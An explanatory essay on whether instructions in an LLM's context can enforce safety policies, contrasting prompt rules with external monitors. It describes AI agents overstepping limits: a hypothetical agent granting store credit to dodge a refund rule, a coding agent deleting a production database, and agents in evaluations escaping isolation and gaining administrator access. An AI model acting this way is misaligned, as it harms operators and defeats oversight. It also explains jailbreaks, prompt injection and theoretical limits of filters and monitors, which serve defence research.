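# Can instructions in a language model's context enforce a safety policy?

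## Policies, enforcement and a model's context

A language model is a program that continues text. Companies now connect these models to software that sends email, edits files and moves money. A safety policy is a stated rule about what such a system may do, output or reveal. For example, a shop might run a customer-service agent, a language model that can use outside software (*tools*) to finish a task. One of its tools issues refunds, and the shop's policy is that refunds over $500 need a manager's approval.

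The shop can keep that rule in three places. It can write the rule into the *system prompt*, the text that the model's deployer puts at the start of every conversation. It can have the rule trained into the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. This training runs the model through many refund conversations and rewards those in which large refunds wait for a manager's approval. Or a programmer can put a few lines of ordinary code between the model and the payment system. The code blocks any refund request above 500 that has no approval on file.

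In ordinary use, the system prompt, the training and the code all appear to have the same effect. A customer asks for an $800 refund, the agent replies that a manager has to approve it, and no refund is paid. But the system prompt and the training influence what the model writes, while the code acts on what the model has already written. Only the code could count as *enforcement* in the strict sense, which means making the forbidden action impossible, or blocking it, whatever the model's output. *Circumvention* means getting a forbidden result past a policy, whether an attacker, an ordinary customer or the model itself causes it.

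### One sequence of tokens

The model's *context* is everything it receives before it answers: the system prompt, the customer's messages, tool results, and any notes stored from earlier conversations. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of *tokens* (words or fragments of words), even though the parts look like separate documents on a developer's screen.

Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* shows how a conversation becomes the text a model receives. The developer's program stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role ("system", "user" or "assistant") and some content. A template then joins the messages into one string, with control tokens between them. In the guide's example, the system message is an instruction to talk like a pirate, and the user message is a question about eating helicopters. The resulting string contains a marker for the system role,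 the instruction, a marker for the user role, the question, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that final marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, because chat models still "continue a sequence of tokens", as the guide puts it.

The role labels also determine which instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's guide to the format of its open gpt-oss models ranks five roles from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. What most people call the system prompt goes in the *developer* message of this format, while the "system" message holds details such as the date and the amount of reasoning wanted. The shop's refund rule would therefore outrank anything a customer typed and any text returned by a tool. Developers train models to follow this order, called the *instruction hierarchy*.

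*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended arrangement, in which models may use tool output as information but never as instructions. It then reports that models infer who is speaking more from style and word choice than from the message's label. Because the label is only one piece of evidence in the sequence, the format does not prevent a low-ranking message from having the effect of a high-ranking one.

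### Tool calls

A model can only write a request to issue a refund, and other software has to carry it out. In OpenAI's format, the model writes the tool's name, then the arguments in a structured form that a program can parse, then a special token that signals a tool call. Generation stops, and software outside the model reads the request, runs the function, adds the result to the sequence as a tool message, and feeds the whole sequence back to the model to continue.

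So in the $800 refund, there is a moment when the model has written "refund tool, order such-and-such, 800" and no money has moved. The shop's code check runs at this point, before the request is executed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) takes this moment as the basic unit of its review. It defines a tool invocation as any request from the model that causes an outside system to read, write, send or compute something, so looking up a customer's address counts as well as paying her.

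### Why the output is a sample

At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that flattens the distribution when raised and sharpens it when lowered. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Since the exponential of any number is above zero, no token's probability is exactly zero.

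In a much simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a customer has demanded an $800 refund and the model can only start a refund call or refer the customer to a manager. Without a rule in the prompt, the manager option scores 2 points higher, and at T = 1 the model starts the forbidden call 12% of the time. When the shop adds its rule to the system prompt, the gap grows to 7 points and the model starts the forbidden call about once in 1,100 conversations. That is a large improvement, but over a thousand such conversations, if they are independent, the chance of at least one breach is still about 60%.

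Lowering the temperature makes random breaches less likely. At T = 0.5 the breach rate in the example falls below one in a million, and many systems can take the top-scoring token every time. But the scores depend on the whole context, so a different message from the customer changes them, and for some messages the prohibited token may score higher. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by Earlence Fernandes, Somesh Jha and colleagues, points out that behaviour can vary between runs on the same input, and that even a deterministic model can produce a prohibited action when an adversary changes the input.

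### Access control and rules engines

Computer security has for decades used *access control* to deal with untrustworthy requests. Each request has a requester, an action, and a target. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making the request, from authorization, which determines whether that requester may take that action on that target. People often confuse the two. The shop's agent has a valid credential for the payment system, but the credential works as well for a $5,000 refund as for a $50 one, so having it doesn't show that a given refund is allowed.

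Large systems divide the work among components, for which NIST's *Glossary*, from the US standards institute, supplies the usual names:

- The *policy decision point* evaluates the applicable policies and computes an answer.
- The *policy enforcement point* carries the answer out, by letting the request through or blocking it.
- The *policy information point* supplies the facts that the decision needs.

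In the shop, a rules engine decides which requests to block, a gateway in front of the payment system blocks them, and a database of managers' approvals supplies the facts for those decisions. The approval has to come from a record that the model cannot edit. If the check accepted the word "approved" in a field that the model had filled in, the outcome would again depend on what the model wrote, and the shop would have gained very little.

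A *rules engine* is a program that evaluates rules that people write separately from the application. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, part of the documentation for Amazon's agent platform, gives an example rule for a refund tool. The rule is written in a policy language called Cedar and permits a request if the user is John, the action is processing a refund, the request goes to the refund gateway, and the amount is under 500. The engine denies everything that no rule permits, and a single matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules. It always returns the same answer for the same request and facts.

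The engine can also return the same wrong answer every time. The English requirement in the AWS documentation limits refunds to $500 or less, but the code tests whether the amount is less than 500, so John cannot refund exactly $500. Elsewhere, AWS words the requirement as "less than $500", which matches the code. The error is minor, but someone has to translate the policy into code, and the engine will enforce any mistakes in the translation.

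A second condition is that the agent's actions must go through the platform's gateway. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the platform intercepts every agent action through that gateway and evaluates it outside the agent's code. If the shop also gave its agent a store-credit tool and connected it directly, bypassing the gateway, the refund rule would not apply to it. Security engineers use the term *reference monitor* for a component that every protected action must pass through, and covering every action is the difficult part of meeting that definition.

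### Four ways the rule can fail

The simplest failure is an ordinary error, made without ill will. In a long conversation where the customer quotes a price in another currency, for example, the agent might write a refund call for $650 that no manager has seen. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) collects evidence of such errors. Even a missing file or a "page not found" message can lead an agent to take actions nobody wanted. The paper also cites a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

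In a *jailbreak*, the adversary is the user, who writes messages designed to make the model break its own rules. The user might, for instance, present a message as coming from someone with more authority. Everything the user sends arrives under the "user" label.

In a *prompt injection*, someone hides an instruction in material that the agent reads while working, such as an email attached to the complaint or a web page about the product, and the model follows it. The customer may be innocent. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a bypass of authorization, in which text with no authority of its own gains the authority of the person the agent is serving. Usage varies, and Ye and colleagues extend "prompt injection" to jailbreaks that impersonate a higher-ranking role.

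In the remaining kind of failure, an agent pursuing its assigned task oversteps its *delegated scope*, meaning what it was told to do or touch. That scope can be narrower than what its permissions allow. This failure needs no attacker, and "error" is the wrong word for it too. Suppose the shop's agent is assigned to resolve complaints. An $800 refund would need a manager, so the agent grants $800 in store credit, which its permissions cover. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a far more serious case, involving agents in internal evaluations at OpenAI with some of the models' safeguards switched off. While pursuing evaluation tasks, and with no outside attacker directing them, the agents broke out of their isolation, compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

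These are four separate problems for a rule in the prompt or in the weights. Evidence that a model resists jailbreaks does not show that it copes with injected text, and neither finding is much evidence about long, dull conversations in which it might just lose track. Whether the cause is error, jailbreak or injection, a check on the refund tool receives the same request for $800 with no approval on file and blocks it for the same reason. The check does not help in the store-credit case, because no request reaches the refund tool.

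### Attack success rate and over-blocking

Researchers usually summarise a defence with two numbers. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of test episodes, that lead to a policy violation. *Over-blocking* is how often the defence refuses requests or actions that the policy allows.

Suppose the shop tests its agent on 1,000 conversations. In 200 of them, a tester tries to get a large refund without approval, and 6 succeed, so the attack success rate is 3%. The other 800 are legitimate requests, either for small refunds or for large ones with approval on record. The agent refuses 40 of these, so the over-blocking rate is 5%. Each rate means little without the other, because an agent that refused every refund would have an attack success rate of 0% but an over-blocking rate of 100%. Fixed checks over-block too. If 8 of the 800 legitimate requests were for exactly $500, the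 error in the Cedar example would block 1% of legitimate requests.

The 3% conceals a good deal. Suppose the 200 attempts consisted of 20 different attack scripts with 10 runs each. Eighteen scripts never worked, one worked once, and one worked 5 times out of 10. The same log then supports three figures:

| What the shop counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful runs among all runs | 6 of 200, or 3% |
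| Scripts that worked at least once | 2 of 20, or 10% |
| Success rate of the best script | 5 of 10, or 50% |

The average describes the shop's exposure only if attackers choose their scripts at random, and they have no reason to. Anyone who learns which script works will use that one, so the relevant figure for them is 50%, or more if they improve the script. Ye and colleagues summarise earlier tests in which models had near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks, yet human attackers routinely reached success rates of 100% against them. A low average over a fixed list of attacks may therefore not hold against attackers who choose or improve their own.

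### Lowering a rate and enforcing a rule

Let p(x) be the probability that the agent breaks the refund rule when its context is x. A benchmark estimates the average of p(x) over a chosen set of contexts. A determined attacker searches for the x that maximizes p(x). Enforcing the rule means making p(x) zero for every x, including contexts nobody has thought to test, and keeping it at zero if the shop later switches models.

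Someone who says that a line in the system prompt "works" may mean either that it lowers p(x) on average or that it brings p(x) to zero everywhere. The first claim is modest and easy to test by comparing the agent's behavior with and without the line. Baracaldo accepts that such instructions can usefully guide a model, but she objects to treating them as enforcement, a practice she has named "Pretty Please". She similarly holds that training reduces violations but that no method to date has eliminated them.

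Even with testing, the strong claim does not follow from the modest one. If the shop runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level (approximately 3 divided by the number of trials). That bound covers only contexts like those tested, and an attacker can choose others.

The case for enforcement has to rest on the structure of the system, in which every refund passes through this code and the code releases nothing above $500 without an approval on record. Such an argument can succeed without assuming anything about the model, which is why *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as an untrusted component. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees depend on the policy as someone specified it, on the trusted parts working correctly, and on there being no way around them.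 It also acknowledges that defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that outside controls take engineering effort and make the system slower and less useful.

The argument covers only the action that the code inspects. With the check in place, the agent can still tell a customer that her $800 is on its way. No money moves, but if the shop's policy also limits what the agent may promise, the code enforces only part of that policy.

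## Theory: what a shared context can and cannot guarantee

Testing cannot show that the breach probability p(x) is zero for every context x, but a mathematical proof might. Since 2023 several groups have asked whether such a proof is possible for a model that reads trusted and untrusted text together, and most have concluded that it is not. Their theorems rest on quite different assumptions, and some of the published conclusions are stronger than the proofs support.

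### Telling trusted text from untrusted text

A model first replaces each token with an *embedding*, a fixed list of numbers for that token. The word "refund" gets the same embedding in the shop's system prompt as in a customer's email. The model's layers then turn embeddings into *hidden states*, lists of numbers that also reflect the surrounding text. They do this through *attention*, which computes a weighted sum over the positions the model has read so far. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask how well anyone could tell from these numbers alone whether text came from the shop or from outside.

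The answer depends on the *total variation distance* (TV) between the two kinds of text, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The best possible classifier assigns each representation to the source more likely to have produced it, so it errs only where the distributions overlap. If both sources are equally common, its error rate is:

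error = (1 − TV) / 2

With a TV of 0.98, the best possible classifier therefore has an error rate of 1%. Out of 1,000 passages, half from the shop and half from outside, it would mislabel about 10. This limit is a standard result in statistics, and lowering it requires changing the representations themselves.

Whether the error is above zero depends on whether the distributions overlap. For raw embeddings they do, because system prompts and customers' messages contain many of the same words. Pant and colleagues compared a collection of system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on the tokenizer.

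But a model can judge a token by more than its embedding, because hidden states also carry information about position and nearby role markers. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap in hidden states instead of proving it. To support the assumption, they used the maximum mean discrepancy to measure how far apart the hidden states of 300 texts of each kind were in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The distance rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 by layer 31. They take this as evidence of overlap at every layer, but two distributions can be close together on this measure without sharing a single point. Ye and colleagues provide better support, because their finding that style outweighs role labels also holds for the model's internal representations.

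Mistaking the source of a text is also different from breaking a rule. The main theorem concerns a property called *Semantic-Faithful Control*. A model has this property if rewording or re-encoding untrusted text without changing its meaning never changes the model's decisions about refusals, tool calls and stored memory. If the shop's agent declines an $800 refund requested in English, it must also decline the same request in Welsh.

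The proof starts from the premise that a useful model has to attend to untrusted text, which therefore influences its decisions. Because trusted and untrusted text overlap, the model cannot perfectly sort text by source and has to rely on what it learned in training. Training covers a finite number of wordings, but a request can be expressed in practically endless ways, so good behaviour on the trained wordings doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

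Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only within the shared representations can guarantee the property. That is correct given their premise that finite training is the only thing to rely on, though it is close to the familiar point that 1,000 clean trials don't guarantee correct behaviour on an input unlike any of them. In the last step of the proof, they infer that the property fails on an unseen wording because nobody can guarantee the right behaviour on it. This doesn't follow, because a model may behave correctly on an input that nobody tested. An agent that refused every refund, whatever it read, would satisfy the property, and so would an agent that granted every refund. This suggests that the property is not quite what a shop would want from a secure system.

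The paper's behavioural test shows the same gap. The test applied five known injection techniques to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each given a financial-services prompt with strict refusal rules. Both models refused every time. The length and framing of their answers changed, but the paper acknowledges that this is not a violation under its strict definition.

### A badly behaved part of the model

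Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, set aside the question of where text comes from. They treat a model as a mixture of two writers, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The badly behaved part has weight a, which is small in a model with good safety training. As the model reads a prompt, the weights shift according to Bayes' rule: a sentence that the bad part was more likely to write than the good part raises the bad part's weight. Suppose each adversarial sentence adds b to the log odds. After n sentences:

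log odds of the bad part = ln(a / (1 − a)) + b·n

For small a, the two parts become equally likely after about ln(1/a)/b sentences. If a is one in a million and b is 1, that is about 14 sentences.

| Adversarial sentences | Weight of the badly behaved part |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 7 | 0.11% |
| 14 | 55% |
| 18 | 98.5% |

The theorem requires more than even odds. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the whole model's expected score must come within some margin ε of the bad part's worst guaranteed level. A prompt of (ln(1/a) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)/b sentences is long enough, which comes to 18 sentences in the example when ε = 0.1. An averaging argument proves that such a prompt exists. Text drawn from the bad part gains more than b per sentence on average, so at least one such text must gain that much.

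The sufficient length grows only logarithmically as a shrinks, so the problem is hard to remove by training. If further training cut a by a factor of a thousand, to one in a billion, the sufficient length would grow by only about seven sentences. Generating 100 answers and returning the best-behaved one would add about five.

On this account, training may even make bad behaviour easier to prompt. Wolf and colleagues measured b as about five times larger in the chat version of a model than in a version without safety training. They offer as an open conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. To illustrate with invented numbers, if training lowered a from one in a thousand to one in a million while raising b from 0.2 to 1, the number of sentences needed for even odds would fall from about 35 to 14.

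### Adding a system prompt

Their second theorem bears directly on the shop's system prompt. It covers a model that always begins with a preset "aligning" text of m sentences, each of which counts as evidence for the good part. The sufficient length becomes:

n = (ln(1/a) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)/b + (b′/b)·m + (s/b)·√(m/δ) + 1

Here b′ is an upper bound on the average log odds each preset sentence adds in favor of the good part, s reflects how much that evidence varies, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails for a particular preset text. From experiments with Llama 2 13B, an open chat model from 2023, the authors estimated b′/b at 1.5 and s/b at 0.35. With those ratios, the earlier values of a and b, and ε and δ both at 0.1, a ten-sentence system prompt raises the sufficient length from 18 to 37, and a forty-sentence prompt raises it to 86. The sufficient length grows with the system prompt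 but stays finite, so within this model no system prompt is long enough to rule out a breach.

The theorem gives a prompt length that is sufficient to misalign the model, not a minimum, so the 37 should not be read as protection. The paper's main text describes the length of the misaligning prompt as necessarily linear in the length of the preset prompt, but the paper concedes in an appendix that shorter prompts may work, so a shop that doubles its system prompt has no proof that an attacker must now write more.

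The researchers could not extract a real "bad part" from the model, so their experiment substituted a copy tuned to show the unwanted behaviour. The chat model lost its good behaviour after roughly three sentences, and a default aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

How far the theorem applies to a refund rule depends on its assumptions. One very strong assumption is that the bad part of the model behaves badly after every possible prompt, including one that states the rule. For the shop, that means part of the model would ignore the $500 limit whatever the prompt said. A model that broke the rule only through occasional sampling noise might have no such part, and then the theorem would not apply.

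The second theorem also assumes that the preset text is typical of what the good part produces. A real system prompt contains instructions that a company wrote for a purpose, and it may be stronger or weaker evidence for the good part than a typical well-behaved paragraph. Finally, the attacker must be able to write a long enough prompt, and Wolf and colleagues accept that a limit on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail. In a conversation, the model's own refusals also count as evidence for the good part, so the prompt length that guarantees misalignment grows with every well-behaved reply.

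### Screening prompts before the model reads them

The shop could instead put a filter in front of the agent to discard harmful messages. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on such filters. The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are cryptographic messages that a sender can lock quickly but that nobody can open without a set amount of computing time, even with many processors in parallel. The result covers filters that let ordinary prompts through and run significantly faster than the model. Under these assumptions, there is a model for which an attacker can easily produce harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from innocent ones.

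The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that every model is like this. The authors acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They defend the speed requirement by arguing that an owner with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead. A shop might still pay for a filter as large as its agent, which the theorem doesn't cover. Two further theorems cover more powerful filters, but only where the model cooperates with the attacker through a shared secret or a published key.

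Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that inspect the model's output, including some that run longer than the model. The result applies only where harm is hard to recognise, since they note that a filter is trivial to build when harmful outputs are easy to identify. A refund call for $800 with no approval on file is easy to identify, so their general conclusion that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety doesn't apply to the shop's code check, although such checks have other limits.

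A filter might also rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, and *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives an impossibility proof for that design. The proof assumes that the rewriting is continuous, so that similar prompts have similar rewritten versions, and that it leaves safe prompts unchanged. A prompt exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The filter leaves those prompts unchanged, so by continuity it must leave the boundary prompt unchanged too. Under further conditions, a region of unsafe prompts beyond the boundary also gets through.

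It is unclear how far the argument applies in practice. Text comes in discrete tokens, so continuity comes only from extending the observed behaviour mathematically. The theorem does not apply to a filter that rejects prompts at some threshold, because the filter's output jumps there.

### Is every learned classifier forgeable?

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, make a more sweeping claim in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. They say that if a system receives trusted and untrusted text in one token stream, and decides what counts as a command from the content and the model's internal computation alone, an attacker can always write something that the system will treat as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability".

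They call this a theorem but follow it with a one-paragraph proof sketch. They argue that any such classifier is a rule of thumb applied to text that the attacker controls, and that such rules are "forgeable by construction", which more or less restates the claim. The claim as stated also has an exception, because a classifier that labels everything as data is useless but cannot mistake data for a command.

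The argument becomes valid if we assume that an attacker can reproduce everything the classifier looks at. If the classifier ever accepts an input as a command, it must accept the same input from an attacker, because its decision depends only on the input. But someone who plants text in an email to the shop does not control the system prompt that precedes it. They also do not control the role markers around it if the shop's software never converts outside text into control tokens. The classifier may still accept the planted text as a command, but this argument does not prove that it must.

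The phrase "non-zero probability" is also ambiguous. Sampling gives every tool call some tiny probability, even after a harmless message. If the theorem means only this, it is true but has little to do with forgery. If it means that an attacker can succeed often enough to matter, the paper argues for it but doesn't prove it.

In a remark after the theorem, Bhattarai and Vu narrow their claim to say that training alone gives no deterministic guarantee when nothing outside the model verifies where text came from. They do not claim that every deployment will fall to an attack or that trained defences never help. The narrower claim is much easier to accept, since a guarantee has to cover every input and training supplies only examples. They compare the situation with databases, which stopped one class of injection attacks by sending commands and data through separate channels. They also argue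 that better alignment would not solve the problem, because even a perfectly aligned model cannot check the origin of a token if its input doesn't contain that information.

### What the theorems leave open

These are mostly existence results. A proof that some prompt breaks the rule doesn't establish how likely anyone is to find that prompt or how much effort the search would take. The theorems concern the largest value of p(x) in the refund example, and they can hold even when the average is one in a million. Pant and colleagues say explicitly that they do not consider all defences equally ineffective, and they recommend combining several imperfect ones.

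Whether a low breach rate is good enough depends on how much damage one breach does. If the shop's agent wrongly paid one large refund in every 100,000 conversations, the owner might well accept the loss. Bhattarai and Vu have in mind cases like stolen credentials, where a 5% attack success rate isn't reassuring because one success may do all the damage.

Ball and colleagues give a different reason to take idealised results seriously. In cryptography, weaknesses that first looked artificial have repeatedly led to real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a cryptocurrency network. The theft exploited a flaw that people had considered a theoretical edge case. This example shows that a contrived construction can matter in practice, but not how often that happens.

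The theorems also do not rule out guarantees for a whole system. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), for instance, contains a machine-checked proof for one design, but the guarantee comes from outside the model. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the system takes away the tools an injection could misuse.

### Giving instructions and data different embeddings

Another response is to change the model so that instructions and data no longer share their representations. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), an early attempt to measure how well models separate the two, covered nine models, none of which had a dedicated mechanism for doing so. The test places an unrelated instruction either among the model's instructions or inside the data, and a model scores well if it carries out the instruction only in the first case. Larger and more capable models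 did no better. GPT-3.5 scored above GPT-4, and the smaller of two Gemma models scored above the larger. These models are now old, but the result gave researchers a reason to try changing the architecture.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives each token two embeddings. A token in an instruction keeps its usual embedding. For a token in data, the model rotates each pair of numbers in that embedding by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The software that assembles the context chooses the version by the text's source, so nothing written in an email can change its label.

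The team fine-tuned several open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, none of which contained attacks. Separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of the same models using ordinary text markers. The average success rate of injections across models fell from 45.6% to 28.1% on one benchmark and from 14.7% to 4.9% on another. An earlier method, which adds a learned offset to data embeddings instead of rotating them, made almost no difference in the same tests.

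Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as the kind of separation their theorem calls for. The 28.1% is hard to reconcile with that claim. In ASIDE, the embeddings carry the label from the first layer, so the model has the information it needs to tell the sources apart. But it still has to read the data, for example to summarise an email, and only training discourages it from acting on what it reads. A model could therefore identify every source correctly, with an error of zero in the TV formula, and still follow an injected instruction.

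The newest proposal changes the attention mechanism itself. In *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026), the application labels every token with one of four origins: the system prompt, the model's own earlier output, the user, or external content. The model adds a learned number to each attention score, depending on the origins of the two tokens involved. Only the number for attention from the model's own output to external content is strongly negative. The paper reports near-zero attack success on four injection datasets, with general usefulness close to the original model's. It also reports that the defence held up against attackers who could see the model's weights and optimise against it.

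If other groups confirm these results, this would be a large improvement on ASIDE. Zhang and colleagues describe the design as enforcing a structural boundary, but the numbers that form the boundary are learned in training and are finite. Attention uses softmax, as next-token selection does, so external text always keeps some weight. Setting these numbers to minus infinity would reduce that direct weight to zero, but the model could then no longer attend to the email while summarizing it.

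The labels also mark where text came from, which is not always who wrote it, so a stranger's message that a customer pastes into the chat arrives as user text. The design leaves attention to user text almost unchanged so that the model can still do what users ask. That text includes messages from the customer demanding an $800 refund. Zhang and colleagues report that the same mechanism can help against jailbreaks, but their main threat model covers only instructions hidden in external content.

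## Theory: what a check outside the model can and cannot enforce

A check outside the model can work without reading the conversation, so it does not have to sort trusted text from untrusted text. Computer scientists have studied such checks since the early 1970s and have fairly exact results about which rules a check can enforce and what must be true of the system around it.

### Anderson's three conditions

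In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. It worried about a user with a legitimate account who wrote programs to reach files above his clearance. As a defence, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended a reference monitor that compares every attempt to use data, a program or a device with a list of what that user may do. The monitor has to meet three conditions:

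- The system always invokes it, with no exempt programs.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The last condition supports the other two, because without it nobody can know that the monitor works correctly and that nothing gets around it.

Anderson applied these conditions to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that protection suspended, so the hardware check was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not meet the conditions either, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

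A line in a system prompt meets none of the conditions. The line is in the context whenever the model writes a refund call, but the call does not pass through it, and the payment software will execute the call whether or not the line had any effect. The line is not tamper-proof either, because although a customer cannot delete it, the customer writes part of the context that determines how the model applies it. The line may be only a dozen words long, but the model that interprets it has billions of weights, which is too many to verify. A rule trained into the weights has the same problems.

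The shop's code check can meet all three conditions, but only if the payment system accepts refund requests only from the check, the agent cannot edit the check's code or the record of approvals, and the programmer keeps the check short. If the agent can run its own scripts on a machine that stores the payment password, the first condition fails, however good the check is.

### What the history of calls can settle

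Anderson's conditions concern how a monitor is built. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a well-built monitor could enforce. He considered monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far and the step now proposed, not about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

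This limits the rules the monitor can enforce. Whether a run of the program breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. Every breach must be detectable after a finite number of steps, and nothing later in the run can undo it. Rules that meet these requirements are called *safety properties*, and Schneider proved that monitors of this kind cannot enforce any others. The result also covers most firewalls and operating-system protections. He adds that replacing the forbidden step with an acceptable one, instead of stopping the program, makes no material difference.

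A limit of $500 on each refund call is a safety property, but a weak one. Two refunds of $300 on the same order both pass, and the shop has paid $600 with no manager involved. With n calls, an agent can pay out up to 500n dollars. To stop this, the check has to remember what it has already let through. Leaving approvals aside, it should allow a refund of amount a on an order only if:

a + (sum of refunds already paid on that order) ≤ 500

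This is also a safety property, because the breach is visible in the call that would take the total past $500. The table shows the amount paid after each of three requests on one order.

| Request | Limit per call | Limit per order |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $300 | $300 |
| $300 | $600 | $300 (second request blocked) |
| $200 | $800 | $500 |

The blocked request adds nothing to the total, so the third request can still go through. The rule also doesn't stop a customer with three orders from collecting $500 on each. To prevent that, the shop needs a total per customer, which the monitor can keep just as easily.

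A monitor can enforce rules about the order of actions with even less memory. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state where sending is allowed and switches permanently to one where it is prohibited when the program first reads a file. A shop could use the same two states to prohibit refunds after its agent has opened an email from outside.

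"Every approved refund is eventually paid" is not a safety property. An unpaid refund might still be paid later, so no finite history shows a breach. Adding a five-day deadline makes the rule a safety property, because a breach is then visible on the sixth day. The monitor still cannot enforce it, because blocking the agent's actions does not stop time from passing. Schneider uses a similar deadline to show that some safety properties are also unenforceable.

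Basin, Jugé and colleagues later added this distinction to the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, which separates actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. A shop's monitor can only observe a chargeback, in which a customer recovers money through the card company. If the agent has already refunded $300 and a $300 chargeback arrives, the customer has received $600. The monitor can therefore enforce a limit on what the agent pays, but not on the total the customer gets back.

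### Rules that the calls do not settle

Suppose the policy permits refunds "only for genuine complaints". One customer's kettle arrived broken, and another customer falsely claims that hers did. In both conversations the agent writes the same call, for a $300 refund on a kettle order. A monitor that checks only the calls must treat both the same way, so it either approves the liar's refund or blocks the honest customer's. More memory would not help, because the calls don't record whether a complaint is genuine.

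The shop could replace the rule with one about something it records, such as "only if the warehouse has logged the returned item as damaged". A monitor can enforce that, but it is a different rule, and under it the shop would refuse a customer whose parcel never arrived. Similarly, Schneider notes that monitors meant to stop information leaks enforce a stricter rule, which implies the intended one but may also block harmless behaviour.

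Alternatively, the shop could ask someone to judge each complaint and pass the verdict to the monitor. *What Can Be Enforced* (Ray, 2026) considers a gate that decides whether to allow each irreversible action before it happens, and that never interferes with a sequence of actions that complies with the rule. The paper proves that such a gate can enforce a safety property if its memory and the facts supplied to it are enough to recognise a breach. The theorem assumes that those facts are correct, so if a language model judges whether a complaint is genuine, the gate will enforce the model's mistakes.

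Those mistakes accumulate over many conversations, as sampling errors do. If a judge has an independent 2% chance of approving each false complaint, it has about a 64% chance of approving at least one of 50 false complaints.

Ray also describes a way to certify a fallible judge statistically. From labelled examples of violations, one sets the judge's threshold so strictly that the average risk of a breach over H steps is at most δ. The certificate holds if future violations resemble the labelled ones, which an attacker has every reason to prevent. Suppose the attacker can alter the text the judge reads and thereby raise its miss rate by up to η at each step. The bound on the risk then becomes:

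δ + H·η

With δ = 5%, 20 steps and η = 3%, the bound is 65%, which is too weak to be a guarantee. The method may also find that only blocking everything qualifies, as happened with all 23 judges that Ray tested with a 5% target. The method needs at least 19 violations to certify 5% even for a perfect judge, and each calibration used only about half of 35, so this result doesn't show that the judges were bad.

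### Holding an action back

Some rules are hard to enforce because the monitor has to decide at once. For example, a rule might require the agent to eventually send the customer a receipt after every refund. When the agent requests the refund, it has not yet written the receipt. If the monitor allows the refund, the agent may never send the receipt, but if the monitor blocks it, it may stop an agent that was about to comply.

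A monitor that can hold the refund avoids the dilemma. It waits for the agent to submit the receipt and then releases both, in order. If the agent never submits it, the monitor keeps holding the refund. A monitor that can suppress an action and insert it later is called an *edit automaton*. Ray uses a rule of the same form, with payments and confirmations, to prove that edit automata can enforce strictly more policies than gates that must decide immediately.

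Holding makes the customer wait for her money, and it works only if the agent can carry on without the real result. The monitor of this type that Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) built for coding agents in *KAIROS* therefore treats actions differently depending on whether the agent needs the real result. The agent runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, and the monitor runs outside it. The monitor can apply a doubtful file change to a copy that only the agent sees. It can also delay a message to an outside party while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. But if the agent needs the actual answer, such as the content of a web page, the monitor has to decide whether to allow the request before it is sent.

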